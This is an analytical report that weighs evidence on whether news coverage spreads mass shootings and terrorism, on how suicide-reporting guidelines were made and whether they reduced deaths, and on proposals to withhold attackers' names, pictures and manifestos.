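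Jetter again found no sign that the group merely rescheduled its attacks. Coverage also increased Google searches for jihad and for an al-Qaeda magazine, but Jetter warns that search data can't fully distinguish sympathy from curiosity.

Al-Qaeda had members, weapons and a campaign to continue, so it could attack again while reporters were paying attention. A lone person who attacks an AI executive's house is unlikely to be able to do that. Any effect of coverage would have to come from other people seeing the news, which is closer to what happens with mass shootings.

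### Television news and mass shootings

Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, studied ABC's evening news from 2006 to 2017. According to an economics blog post with the same title (2022), mass shootings occurred on 265 of the 4,383 days, with two on nine of those days, and ABC broadcast 490 segments about shootings. Jetter and Walker used 158 earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic eruptions as an instrument. All were in countries where at least 50,000 American emigrants live, because American broadcasters are likely to cover disasters there.

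An increase of one standard deviation in shooting news, or 0.389 segments a day, raised the number of mass shootings by about 0.73 standard deviations. That increase in news is more than three times the daily average. If the outcome is a weekly count, as in an earlier version of the paper, the effect is roughly one additional shooting every two weeks, on top of an average of one every 16 days.

The claim that news coverage explains more than half of all mass shootings comes from the earlier version, Jetter and Walker's *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (2018), which put the share at 55% in one passage and 58% in another. It used different data from the later version, covering 912 shootings between January 2013 and June 2016 in which at least four people were shot but not necessarily killed. The share fell to 32% when Jetter and Walker left out 2016, and rose to 96% when they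 predicted deaths in mass shootings instead of the number of shootings. Because the estimate varies this much, it is a poor basis for saying how many shootings less coverage would prevent.

The working paper also used a different instrument, deaths from extreme temperatures and wildfires. Its summary of the data implies that these killed as many as 223,000 people in one day, which can't be right for those years, so at least the units must be wrong. Two different sets of disasters led to the same broad conclusion, which is somewhat reassuring. But researchers can choose among many kinds of disaster, and readers can't tell how many other choices would have given the same answer.

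Without the instrument, the 2018 analysis found practically no relationship between coverage and later shootings, and the estimate was precise. For this and the instrumented result both to be right, something else must have almost exactly offset a large effect of coverage. Jetter and Walker suggest that social tension or a crime wave might reduce coverage of individual shootings while making further ones more likely. This is possible, but they offer no direct evidence that it happened on the necessary scale.

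They tested whether shooters avoided days with many disaster deaths and found no sign of it. Leaving out American disasters barely changed the result, which makes it less likely that bad weather in the United States affected shootings directly. The concern with the 2022 version is its small number of independent episodes. The 158 disasters covered 950 days, but 132 of them were earthquakes, which usually count as single-day events, so most of the days probably came from the 26 epidemics and eruptions. If a few of the longer ones happened to coincide with periods with few mass shootings, the results would wrongly suggest that a lack of news coverage was the cause.

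The evidence that coverage adds attacks instead of bringing them forward is also weaker for mass shootings than for terrorism. In the 2018 paper, Jetter and Walker estimated the number of additional shootings over periods of one to fourteen days. The estimate rose up to seven days, then shrank, and was indistinguishable from zero by about twelve. They interpret this as the effect wearing off. But the periods appear to be cumulative, so shootings added in the first week should still be in the two-week total. If that total returned to normal, the second week must have had fewer shootings than usual, as one would expect if some attackers had acted earlier than planned. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether this happened. In the 2022 version, the effect faded after three to four weeks, which raises the same question if those periods are cumulative too.

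Jetter and Walker advise journalists to report less on mass shootings. Their results, if correct, support this advice because they measured the amount of coverage. They did not examine what the segments contained, so their work gives no direct support to norms about how to cover attacks, or to campaigns to withhold attackers' names. For AI companies, a rule based on this work would mean fewer stories about attacks, with no guidance on how to write the rest.

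### Were the shooters looking for fame?

The 2022 paper includes three tests of why coverage might lead to shootings. Jetter and Walker first checked whether shooting news was related to murder in general and found no relationship. This counts against the idea that such news makes people more inclined to kill by any means. It doesn't exclude a small effect, because the United States has so many murders that a few more would be hard to detect.

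Jetter and Walker then looked at days when other news would predictably dominate, such as during the Super Bowl, the Olympics and the Academy Awards. A shooter who wanted publicity should avoid those days, but they found no sign that shooters did. The blog post concludes that the result "would seem to rule out fame as a significant motivator".

That goes too far, because those three events covered only about 126 days in the 12 years of the study, and about eight mass shootings would be expected in that time at the average rate. Even if a desire for fame had halved that number, a statistical test would have missed the difference more often than not. Most mass shootings are also very different from the attacks that make national news. Many happen in private and have specific targets, as The Trace explains, and a man who kills his family is unlikely to time the killing for news coverage. Fame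 could matter to a minority of public attackers without affecting the overall pattern. Terrorists, by contrast, did attack less during football World Cups in Jetter's data, which is consistent with a desire for publicity.

In the third test, mass shootings were more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest earlier ones. Jetter and Walker interpret this as imitation, and conclude that the three tests together favour behavioural contagion over fame-seeking. But anniversaries don't distinguish the two very well, because an attacker might choose the date either as a tribute to an earlier attacker or to get reporters to mention both attacks together. Anniversaries also bring new coverage, so the pattern could be a response to the old attack itself or to the stories about it.

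### What Towers and colleagues measured

Before Jetter and Walker's work, the best-known evidence of contagion was the finding by Towers and colleagues that a mass killing raises the risk of another for about 13 days. Towers and colleagues had no data on media coverage, and they say they tested for contagion "by whatever means". Campus Safety's *Research Shows Mass Shootings Are ‘Contagious’* (2015) was therefore wrong to report that the study showed national media coverage makes further attacks more likely.

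In their model, the expected number of killings on any day is a background rate plus a temporary increase after each earlier killing. The background rate can drift over time, and it is adjusted for the day of the week or the season where the data show such patterns. The temporary increase fades exponentially. Towers and colleagues tested whether the model fitted the dates better with this increase than without it.

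| Events in the United States | Number | Further events per event (95% interval) | Average duration in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13 (4 to 47) |
| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 12 (3 to 90) |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 13 (5 to 53) |
| Mass shootings with at most three people killed | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 (0 to 90) |

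An estimate of 0.30 means three further killings for every ten. The 13 days are an average, so newsrooms can't assume the danger has passed by day 14. In a model of this kind, about 37% of the further killings happen later than the average, and the data are compatible with an average anywhere from four days to nearly seven weeks.

The contagion estimate for less deadly shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings with firearms, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The results therefore give no good reason to think that heavily covered attacks are more contagious. Towers and colleagues nevertheless suggest that less deadly shootings are so common that they cause less of a sensation, and Pacific Standard took the contrast with mass killings as a sign that attacks with a lot of media attention inspire others.

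Towers and colleagues also found that killings close together in time weren't especially close geographically. They point out that national coverage could produce this pattern. So could anything else that affects the whole country at once, such as a holiday or bad economic news.

### The same killings, two answers

Lankford and Tomek compared the same 232 killings with random dates and found no evidence of contagion. In their reply, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) explain how this could happen. Lankford and Tomek had counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. Random dates would give 69% and the contagion model 71%, so the count could hardly distinguish between them. The real figure was 71%. The contagion model predicts more gaps of a few days and fewer gaps of over about a week than random dates would, and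 by day 14 these differences nearly cancel out.

Towers and colleagues are right that Lankford and Tomek's test was too coarse to rule out contagion. When they used the exact number of days between killings, the contagion model fitted clearly better than a model with random dates. They then applied both models, unchanged, to 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017, and the contagion model again did better.

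The contagion model's better fit doesn't prove contagion, though, because the random model in this comparison assumes that killings are equally likely at all times. Anything that makes killings more common in some weeks than in others would produce more short gaps and favour the contagion model, even if no killer had heard of another. The original 2015 analysis handled this better by letting the background rate change, but a slowly moving average can't capture a cause that lasts only a few days.

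Towers and colleagues noticed that the excess of killings seemed to peak a day or two after an attack, and suggested that this might match the time coverage takes to build up. They left measuring coverage to future research.

### Studies that counted the coverage

In *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021) measured news coverage of mass public shootings since 2000, leaving out family killings and gang violence. According to The Trace, they counted stories in more than a dozen major newspapers, several television news programmes and the Associated Press wire. Their model estimated the effect of shootings on coverage and of coverage on shootings at the same time. Coverage rose sharply after a public shooting, especially in the first three days, but the extra coverage had little effect on the number of later shootings. The results also appear to rule out strong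 short-term contagion of any kind.

James Alan Fox told The Trace that clusters can reflect outside forces such as the economy, or school shootings happening only when schools are open. The school example is a weak objection to the 2015 study, because Towers and colleagues adjusted for the school year. Fox's general point is sound, though, and his team's choice of events was sensible, because if national news spreads mass shootings, the effect should be easiest to see in the attacks that national news covers.

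But those attacks are rare. The data Diouane and Silver used include 123 public mass shootings from about 2000 to September 2024, or roughly five a year. With so few events, researchers can exclude a large effect but not a modest one. Fox and colleagues also had no instrumental variable, so something they didn't measure could have hidden an effect of coverage, as Jetter and Walker believe happened in their own simple comparison. Walker told The Trace that the two teams had used different samples and methods, and that their differing findings were "not totally surprising."

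Other research on the amount of attention points the other way but is easier to explain without contagion. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* counted online reports about the previous mass shooting and found that more coverage was associated with more shootings, even after allowing for the passage of time. It looked only at the most recent shooting and couldn't measure social media's influence. Pacific Standard describes another study in which a second school shooting within a week was over 50% more likely when more than 10 in every million tweets mentioned a "school shooting". Neither study had anything like Jetter's disasters to separate the effect of attention from the effect of whatever attracted it.

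Nobody seems to have repeated Jetter and Walker's experiment with different disasters or broadcasters since 2022. Newer work again analyzes the dates of attacks. According to Diouane and Silver, a 2025 study by Hornberger, King and Jacobson found no prominent contagion among public mass killings, but some evidence of a subtle effect.

Diouane and Silver's own 2026 study did not measure news coverage either, and they say they weren't testing whether shootings are contagious. They found that attacks with a surviving perpetrator led to attacks in which the perpetrator died, an effect that lasted about 20 days. They suggest that trials and investigations keep a surviving attacker in the news longer.

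Diouane and Silver's separate analyses of the years before and after 2000 cast doubt on the 20-day estimate. The same influence lasted 2.3 days in the earlier period and 4.4 days in the later one. Public mass shootings became more frequent over those decades, but the model assumes a constant background rate within each analysis. Fitting it to the whole period may therefore count part of the long-term increase as slow contagion. Diouane and Silver acknowledge that the full-period model fits poorly for attacks in which the perpetrator died.

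Mohiyeddini argues that the conflicting studies of mass killings don't really contradict each other because they measure different things. That is a fair point about statistical studies and individual cases, but not about Towers's team and Lankford and Tomek, who asked the same question about the same killings. All the statistical studies here test for an increase within days or weeks, so they would miss attackers who strike years after their role models. If imitation usually takes that long, an outlet that shows restraint for two weeks and then publishes a long profile of the attacker on the anniversary has probably been careful at the wrong time.

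## How suicide-reporting guidelines were made and what changed after them

Guidelines for reporting on suicide go back to the 1980s, and researchers have tried to measure whether newsrooms follow them and whether fewer people die as a result. Studies of contagion can't answer either question, because they measure only what happens when coverage grows or shrinks.

### The Vienna subway

Suicides on Vienna's subway, which opened in 1978, rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for the press and began talking to newspapers. Suicides and attempts on the subway fell from 19 in the first half of that year to 3 in the second, according to the review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess,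 1994) put the fall in suicides at 75% and reported that it had lasted five years. A follow-up by Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, found that the numbers were still fairly low in 1996.

If the risk had been the same all year, a split as uneven as 19 and 3 would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. But the association acted because the numbers were unusually high, and unusually high numbers tend to fall back anyway. That explanation is less convincing because the numbers stayed low for a long time, though something else in the city or on the subway could also have changed for good. According to the railway review, the 1994 study found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports, which counts against the idea that reports were setting off the clusters. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide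 hotspots*, a review of prevention at places where suicides are frequent, found no other study of reporting guidance at a single site, so there is also little to compare Vienna with.

The Vienna guidelines recommended short reports or none at all, and Sonneck and colleagues describe an agreement to abstain from reporting on suicides. In 1988 the press reported no subway suicides. For these deaths, then, Vienna adopted something close to a norm against covering the subject. People often cite Vienna as proof that careful reporting saves lives, but its results can't show what would have happened if newspapers had run the same number of stories with calmer headlines and fewer details.

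### Recommendations in the United States and from WHO

Many American prevention specialists also tried to keep suicide out of the news, but reporters often wrote the stories anyway, without expert help. In November 1989, health officials and suicide researchers met journalists from around the country to find a better approach. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the results in April 1994 as *Suicide Contagion and the Reporting of Suicide*.

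The participants agreed that officials should not tell reporters what to report or how to write it. Officials should instead explain the risk of contagion and suggest ways to reduce it, and they should avoid answering "no comment", since that gives up any influence over the story. The participants also listed seven features of coverage that they believed made imitation more likely:

- simplistic explanations
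- repetitive or excessive coverage
- sensational treatment
- technical details of the method
- presenting suicide as a way to achieve something
- glorifying the person who died
- describing only that person's good qualities

They acknowledged that the research was incomplete, so the list was partly expert opinion.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first guidelines in 2000, written by the suicide researcher Diego de Leo. It revised them in 2008, 2017 and 2023 with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The 2008 recommendations, summarised on one page by WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), were mostly things to avoid. Later versions gave more space to stories of people who had come through a crisis, as evidence for the Papageno effect accumulated. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023) encourages journalists to look for such stories even when there is no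 death to report. WHO also warns that flooding a community with stories about suicide, even educational ones, can do harm.

In its 2023 advice, WHO recommends that journalists who mention the method do so only once, in general terms and in the middle of the story. It suggests putting suicide stories on the inside pages, and it opposes any interview with a child who has lost a parent to suicide. Most of these recommendations are manner norms, and WHO accepts that journalists will report a suicide they consider newsworthy. The advice to leave out the method, the site and the details of a suicide note is closer to a subject norm, because each of these facts can occasionally matter to the public.

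WHO sometimes overstates the evidence. It attributes the average 13% rise in suicides after a celebrity's death to "sensationalist" reporting, although the studies behind that figure did not rate the coverage.

### What changed in newspapers

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete evidence on whether journalists follow such advice. The meta-analysis covers 15 studies from 11 countries. Fourteen measured reporting quality, meaning the share of news items that follow a given recommendation, and three counted suicides.

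The guidelines differed between countries, so the team matched each piece of advice to the closest of WHO's 14 recommendations from 2023. For each recommendation, they divided the share of items that followed it after the guidelines by the share that followed it before. A ratio of 1.33 means that the share rose by a third.

| Purpose | WHO recommendation | Studies | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
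| Give useful information | Educate the public with accurate facts | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| | Explain where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| | Report stories of coping and seeking help | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Leave out risky details | Don't describe the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| | Don't name or describe the site | 7 | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.38) |
| | Don't report the details of a suicide note | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |
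| Avoid misleading accounts | Don't reduce a suicide to a single cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| | Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide | 11 | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Limit prominence | Don't use sensational language in headlines | 12 | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.13) |
| | Don't make suicide the top story or repeat it unduly | 6 | 0.98 (0.78 to 1.12) |
| | Don't use photographs, recordings or social media links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
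| Take care with people | Be especially careful with celebrity suicides | 5 | 1.79 (0.82 to 3.91) |
| | Be careful when interviewing bereaved people | 5 | 1.03 (1.00 to 1.06) |
| | Recognise that the story may affect journalists themselves | 0 | Not measured |

Reporting clearly improved on three recommendations: giving accurate facts, leaving out the method and not blaming a single cause. The other ten that researchers measured showed no clear change, but for different reasons. The estimates for information about help, stories of coping and celebrity suicides are large but very uncertain. For headlines, photographs and interviews with bereaved people, the estimates are precise and close to 1, so the guidelines probably made little difference. Advice on the site and on sensational language may have helped a little. Prominence and suicide notes, if anything, got slightly worse. (The interval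 published for prominence doesn't fit its estimate, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.)

These ratios are easy to misread, as two of the studies show. *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting* (Armstrong, Haregu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine daily newspapers in the state of Tamil Nadu in 2016 and 2023, before and after the Press Council of India adopted WHO's guidelines in 2019. The share of articles that left out the suicide method rose from 7.3% to 13.5%, a ratio of 1.85, but 86.5% of articles still mentioned it in 2023.

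Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement*, found a much bigger change in Toronto. They compared 450 articles from the six years before a campaign to involve Canadian journalists with 218 from the three years after its main activities. The share that mentioned the method fell from 52.7% to 17.9%. But the share that left it out rose by a factor of 1.74, less than in Tamil Nadu, because many Toronto articles had already left it out before the campaign.

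Even the Toronto figures partly reflect a change in what newspapers wrote about. The share of articles focused on a particular person's death or suicidal crisis fell from 78% before the campaign to 34% afterwards, when more articles dealt with research and public policy. Articles about policy have little reason to mention a suicide method. Assuming that only articles about particular people mentioned one, the share of those articles that did so fell from 67% to 52%, a much smaller drop than the one across all articles. The share of articles that described the method in detail rose from 12% to 17%, though chance could explain the increase.

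That last result also matters for the meta-analysis, because Scotti Requena and colleagues chose one measure at random when a study had measured the same recommendation in several ways. For Toronto, using the measure of detailed descriptions of the method instead of any mention of it would turn a large improvement into a slight decline.

The improvement on single-cause explanations is the least convincing of the three. The share of articles giving such explanations rose from 8.7% to 20.6% in Toronto and from 53.4% to 70.7% in Tamil Nadu. The meta-analysis includes both studies, so its average improvement combines places where reporting got better with places where it got worse. A check for missing studies also found a lopsided pattern for this recommendation that would rarely arise by chance.

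Newspapers in both places rarely publish the stories of coping that WHO now emphasizes. The Canadian campaign encouraged stories of survival, but fewer than 4% of the 3,065 Toronto articles from 2020 and 2021 told one, while 55% told the story of a death or an attempt. Armstrong and colleagues found one article about someone overcoming a suicidal crisis in their 2016 sample and none in 2023. Cutting a detail from an existing story may be easier for editors than finding a different kind of story.

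All of this evidence compares reporting before and after guidelines appeared, so some of the improvement could have come from growing openness about mental health instead. Where studies measured reporting several times after the guidelines, the meta-analysis used only the first measurement, so it can't show whether the improvements lasted.

### Did fewer people die?

The three studies that counted suicides give a pooled rate ratio of 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 16% fall in suicides to an 11% rise.

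The guidelines may still have worked, because even successful guidelines might have only a small effect on the annual total. Suppose two celebrities die by suicide each year, and each death is followed by a 13% rise lasting one month. The additional deaths would equal about 2% of a normal year's total. Guidelines that prevented all of them would produce a rate ratio of about 0.98, which these studies could not distinguish from no effect. Preventing 2% of suicides would still be worthwhile for a measure that costs so little.

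Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to cause harm. Their conclusion is reasonable, since it is hard to see how leaving the suicide method out of a news story would lead to more deaths, but the pooled figure doesn't establish it.

The Austrian evaluation found the clearest benefit. Using a time-series model of annual suicide figures, it estimated that there were 81 fewer suicides a year after 1987 than expected from the earlier pattern (interval 13 to 149), or about one fewer per 100,000 people. The fall came mainly from the part of the country where the cooperating newspapers were most widely read. This is better evidence than the national figure alone, because an improvement in the economy or in mental health care would not necessarily follow newspaper readership. But the regions could still have differed in other ways.

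The first Canadian study, *Changes in Suicide Reporting Quality and Deaths in Ontario* (2021), examined guidelines that the Canadian Psychiatric Association published in 2009. The researchers coded 988 articles from 12 publications and compared suicides in Ontario from 2002 to 2008 with those from 2009 to 2015. Ten potentially harmful features became less common, and messages of hope became four times as common, but suicides did not change. The researchers suggest that the association had not promoted its guidelines widely enough. This doesn't fully explain the result, because reporting in major publications improved anyway. Perhaps the improvement was too small to affect deaths, or the features that matter most did not change.

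In the second Canadian study, Sinyor and colleagues coded articles and also counted suicides in the Greater Toronto Area. The monthly average fell 11%, from 70.1 before the campaign to 62.2 after it. Using a time-series model that adjusted for population, consumer prices and unemployment, they estimated a fall of 5.4 deaths a month. The margin of error ran from about 12 fewer deaths a month to one more, so the fall was not statistically significant.

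This result is especially hard to interpret because the COVID-19 pandemic fell within the period after the campaign. In the model, months with higher unemployment had fewer suicides, the opposite of what most people would expect. This is probably because unemployment rose during the pandemic while suicides did not. If so, the model was partly adjusting for the pandemic and not for ordinary economic hardship.

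Combining these studies creates further problems. The original evaluations accounted for existing trends, but Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled simple comparisons of the suicide rate before and after the guidelines. Austria's rate fell by about 35% over 18 years, and in a simple comparison, the effects of other causes of that decline are attributed to the guidelines. The two Canadian studies also share some deaths, because the Greater Toronto Area is in Ontario. For example, a suicide in Toronto in 2012 counts as "after" in the first study and "before" in the second.

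Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, also co-wrote all three outcome studies and helped lead the 2017 and 2023 WHO revisions. Neither Canadian study reported a significant benefit, so there is no sign that the researchers hid unwelcome results. Still, evaluations by people who did not help write guidelines would be useful.

Larger claims about lives saved need similar caution. WHO credits the Austrian guidelines with a 20% fall in Vienna's overall suicide rate, far more than expected from removing the effects of a few widely reported deaths. The University of Toronto's *Medicine Faculty Help Draft Guidelines for Reporting on Suicide* gives an estimate of more than 40 deaths prevented each year in Canada, but neither Canadian evaluation demonstrated a benefit.

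### Why Austria might have done better

Scotti Requena and colleagues think journalists' involvement helps explain the difference. Some Austrian newspapers agreed to cooperate, and the benefit was greatest where those newspapers were most widely read. In Canada, journalists and psychiatrists gave newsrooms conflicting advice for several years.

In April 2014 Canadian journalists released their own guide, *Mindset*. It shared some of the experts' advice, such as leaving out details of the method, but it dismissed the idea that news reports lead to imitation and urged journalists to "cover suicides the same way they cover murders". Sinyor and colleagues compared the eight months after the guide's release with the same months of the previous year and found no reduction in harmful content. Detailed descriptions of methods and simplistic explanations became more common, but so did articles that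 mentioned alternatives to suicide.

The psychiatrists began their own campaign in November 2015, partly because *Mindset* worried them. They held two forums with international experts, organised sessions for journalists at psychiatric conferences and spoke at the Canadian Association of Journalists' annual meeting. One of *Mindset*'s main authors later helped write the psychiatrists' updated 2018 guidelines, and members of the psychiatrists' group advised on *Mindset*'s third edition. The 2020 edition calls contagion "a clinical concern supported by robust evidence".

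Reporting improved more consistently once the advice agreed. This fits the idea that cooperation matters but doesn't prove it, because the pandemic began and the subjects of articles changed at about the same time. Australia offers some further support for the idea. Its guidelines drew on journalists' advice, and the people promoting them visited newsrooms, gave briefings and answered individual questions. Reporting there improved on several recommendations that other countries struggled to follow, including caution about celebrity suicides.

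Scotti Requena and colleagues planned to test whether stronger promotion of the guidelines led to better results, but they couldn't because many studies did not describe any promotion, and they could not tell whether that meant there had been none. They also write that the Canadian results were better in Ontario than in Canada as a whole, but neither Canadian outcome study counted deaths nationwide.

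Austria's apparent success has other possible explanations. Its newspapers had covered subway suicides very dramatically, so they had more room to improve than newspapers that were already fairly careful. The Vienna agreement also went much further than most guidelines by removing many stories entirely. If leaving out those stories produced the benefit, cooperation mattered mainly because it persuaded editors not to publish them. Other countries could copy the meetings and friendly relations without getting the same result.

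### Objections from journalists

The most common objection to the guidelines is that they are a form of censorship. Media Diversity Institute's *Reporting Suicide*, written by journalists for journalists, gives advice on challenging myths about suicide but warns against hiding the facts. It also argues that suicides in prisons, hospitals and police custody should be investigated because they may reveal failures of supervision and care.

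Mark Sinyor, who led the Canadian evaluations, has replied that the guidelines aim to equip journalists, not to stop them from discussing suicide. That is a fair description of most of the advice, since a reporter can add a helpline number or an editor can move a story off the front page without hiding bad care. His reply is a weaker defence of the advice on method and location, because an article about repeated deaths in one prison has to name the prison, and a reporter may need to explain in general terms which safety measure failed. The CDC's recommendations allow for this because they advise against technical detail rather than any mention of the method. An editor can apply the same distinction by asking whether a detail shows what the institution did wrong or only how the person died.

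Some journalists have also doubted that contagion happens. The first edition of *Mindset* stated that fears of contagion were not "borne out in the long run by independent statistics". The evidence on celebrity suicides is a good answer to this, since an average rise of 8% to 13% over a few weeks matters even if it barely affects the annual total. But journalists are right that nobody has reliably linked most individual recommendations to deaths. A reporter could accept that news of a celebrity's suicide is dangerous and still doubt that keeping the word "suicide" out of a headline makes a difference.

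Journalists routinely consider risks they can't control, for example when they decide whether to identify a witness. They can consider the risk to a vulnerable reader in the same way, even though they can't know how any one reader will respond to an article. A further complaint about the guidelines is that reporters shouldn't have to answer for such consequences, but it is more useful to ask how much the public would lose without a particular detail. An article can usually omit the details of a method with very little loss to readers, but they may lose a great deal if it doesn't name a negligent hospital.

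### Uneven compliance and Guyana's law

Voluntary guidelines work only in newsrooms that choose to follow them. In Tamil Nadu, two English-language newspapers accounted for most of the improvement, and Armstrong and colleagues found almost no improvement at any individual Tamil-language paper. At *The Hindu*, an English-language daily, the share of suicide articles that mentioned the suicide method fell from 85.7% to 14.3%. The later figure represents two of only 14 articles, but the paper also published far fewer suicide articles per day than before.

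The difference may have arisen because a national project that monitored suicide reporting in India concentrated on English-language media. In earlier interviews, the same researchers found that crime reporters worked closely with the police to produce short, routine reports of suicides, and that newsrooms used the stories to attract readers. A guideline is unlikely to change these practices unless senior editors want them to change. The three newspapers that published the most suicide articles per day in 2023 were all in Tamil, so the guidelines had the least effect on the newspapers that covered suicide most.

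Some countries have put suicide guidelines into journalists' professional codes, and Guyana restricts suicide reporting by law. Guyana also introduced voluntary guidelines in 2021, with a one-day consultation for editors from all the major media companies. The meta-analysis compares Guyanese reporting in the year before those guidelines with the year after, so it tests the guidelines, not the legal restriction.

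The main argument for a law is that it could apply to newspapers that ignore voluntary advice. But it also takes the final decision away from editors. An editor who believes readers need a particular fact about a death in custody can depart from a guideline and defend the choice in public. Under a legal restriction, the same editor risks a penalty and may leave out even lawful details to be safe. This chilling effect would most affect stories about powerful institutions, which are the most likely to have lawyers looking for a breach.

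## Rules for covering attackers: names, pictures and manifestos

American newspapers are free to name mass shooters, and campaigners are asking them to stop voluntarily. In *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, but Report Everything Else*, the criminologists Lankford and Madfis (2018) ask news organisations to leave out the names and pictures of past and present mass shooters, and to report everything else in as much detail as they like. They make an exception while police are searching for a suspect, and they accept images with real news value if an editor blurs the attacker's face.

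Lankford advocates these rules even though his study with Tomek found no short-term contagion. He and Madfis think the evidence for imitation over longer periods is clearer. For example, they cite a count of at least 32 attackers who saw the two Columbine High School shooters of 1999 as role models.

The No Notoriety campaign, which Tom and Caren Teves founded after a gunman killed their son in a Colorado cinema in 2012, is less strict about names. According to its *Q & A With Our Founders*, the campaign wants reporters to use an attacker's name only once per story. It also wants them never to print a manifesto, which Lankford and Madfis would allow.

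UNESCO's handbook *Terrorism and the Media* (2017), by the Belgian journalist Jean-Paul Marthoz, covers much more than attackers' fame. According to Ziauddin's *A primer for covering terrorism* (2017), it includes advice on interviewing members of terrorist groups, reporting on trials and staying safe. The table uses its five ground rules, as listed in the European Federation of Journalists' *UNESCO launches a handbook for journalists covering terrorism* (2017).

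| Subject | Lankford and Madfis | No Notoriety | UNESCO's five ground rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's name | Leave it out | Once per story, never in a headline | No rule |
| Attacker's picture | Leave it out or blur the face | No gratuitous use, and never at the top of a front page | Publish images that serve the public interest and don't spread propaganda |
| Manifesto | Report as much as desired | Never print it | No separate rule |
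| Attacker's life and motives | Report as much as desired | Report facts, without flattering detail | Describe the act before interpreting it |
| Suspect at large | Publish the name and picture | Publish them if that helps to catch the suspect | No rule |
| Victims | No rule | Give them more prominence | Ask for consent and respect their dignity |
| Figures and rumours | No rule | No rule | Check where figures come from, and track and correct rumours |

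Naming an attacker once instead of ten times is a manner norm, because readers still learn the name. Omitting the name withholds a fact, so it is a subject norm, though a narrow one. A ban on printing manifestos withholds much more. It also addresses a danger that Lankford and Madfis's rule does not, since an attacker who mainly wants to spread an idea might be happy to see it printed without a name. Lankford and Madfis acknowledge that some imitators are drawn to an earlier attacker's claim that violence was justified, rather than to the fame.

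### From a wish for fame to fewer attacks

The argument for withholding names has four steps:

1. Some attackers want fame.
2. News coverage gives it to them.
3. Leaving out names and pictures gives them less of it.
4. Fewer people therefore attack.

There is good evidence that some attackers want fame. Lankford found 24 who clearly showed this motive, and several attackers contacted television stations. On average, fame-seekers killed and wounded more than twice as many people as other active shooters. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because police and reporters search the writings of the deadliest attackers most thoroughly and so are more likely to find a wish for fame there.

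Most attackers probably have motives other than fame. A Secret Service review of attacks in public places from 2016 to 2020 found that the typical attacker acted on a personal grievance, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Service Finds One Fourth of Mass Attackers Motivated by Conspiracy Theories*. Someone with a grievance may also like the idea of fame but be willing to attack without it.

The evidence that coverage makes attackers famous is even better. In the study of newspaper photographs that Pacific Standard describes, attackers appeared far more often than individual victims. Lankford told The Journalist's Resource that the younger Boston Marathon bomber received nearly $10 million worth of free publicity in the month of the attack. *No Name, No Face, No Nothing* (Haynes, 2022) cites a study which found that each additional injured person raised the odds of coverage in the *New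 York Times* by 25%, so an attacker who wants attention has a reason to hurt more people.

It is less clear how much an attacker's fame depends on being named. Lankford and Madfis argue that the public learns nothing from an attacker's particular name or face, but that attackers care a great deal about both. Yet "the Columbine shooters" are famous as a pair, and many people who know about them couldn't name them. A detailed life story can also make an unnamed attacker a role model. Lankford and Madfis want to keep such details because they help families recognise warning signs and because researchers rely on news reports for data. If imitation depends on personal resemblance, their rule may allow the most harmful details.

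No study appears to have measured attacks before and after newsrooms adopted a no-notoriety rule. The closest, *News media heeding call to limit naming perpetrators in mass shootings* (Hrach, 2022), examined how often articles named the attacker in the week after US mass shootings between 1999 and 2021. It found that, after allowing for the number of deaths, naming began to decline in 2012. Hrach writes that his research can't determine whether the decline prevented shootings or made them more likely.

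A before-and-after study would also be very unlikely to detect a realistic effect. The United States has roughly five public mass shootings a year. If a rule reduced that to four, and nothing else changed, researchers would need data from about 70 years before the rule and 70 years after it to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Even if the rule prevented a third of the attacks, they would need more than 20 years of data from each period.

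The psychologist Jennifer Johnston has predicted a reduction of that size. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Reporters shouldn’t profile mass shooters, say experts* (2018), she based it on the finding by Towers and colleagues that each mass killing leads to about 0.3 more. Her estimate assumes that the media stop covering mass shootings nationally and stop publishing names, faces and life stories, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of withholding names alone. It also relies on the untested assumption that coverage causes all the contagion in the model. The article adds that the change would save hundreds of lives a year, but Towers's team studied only about 29 killings a year, so preventing a third of them would save that many lives only if each killed 20 or more people.

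James Alan Fox accepts that there is a contagion effect but thinks it is "not related so much to naming the shooters", according to Northeastern University's *The Odessa Police Chief Is Refusing to Name the Mass Shooter*. However, 149 experts signed a letter supporting Lankford and Madfis's proposal. The letter shows that many specialists find the argument plausible, but their support can't replace a test of whether the proposal works.

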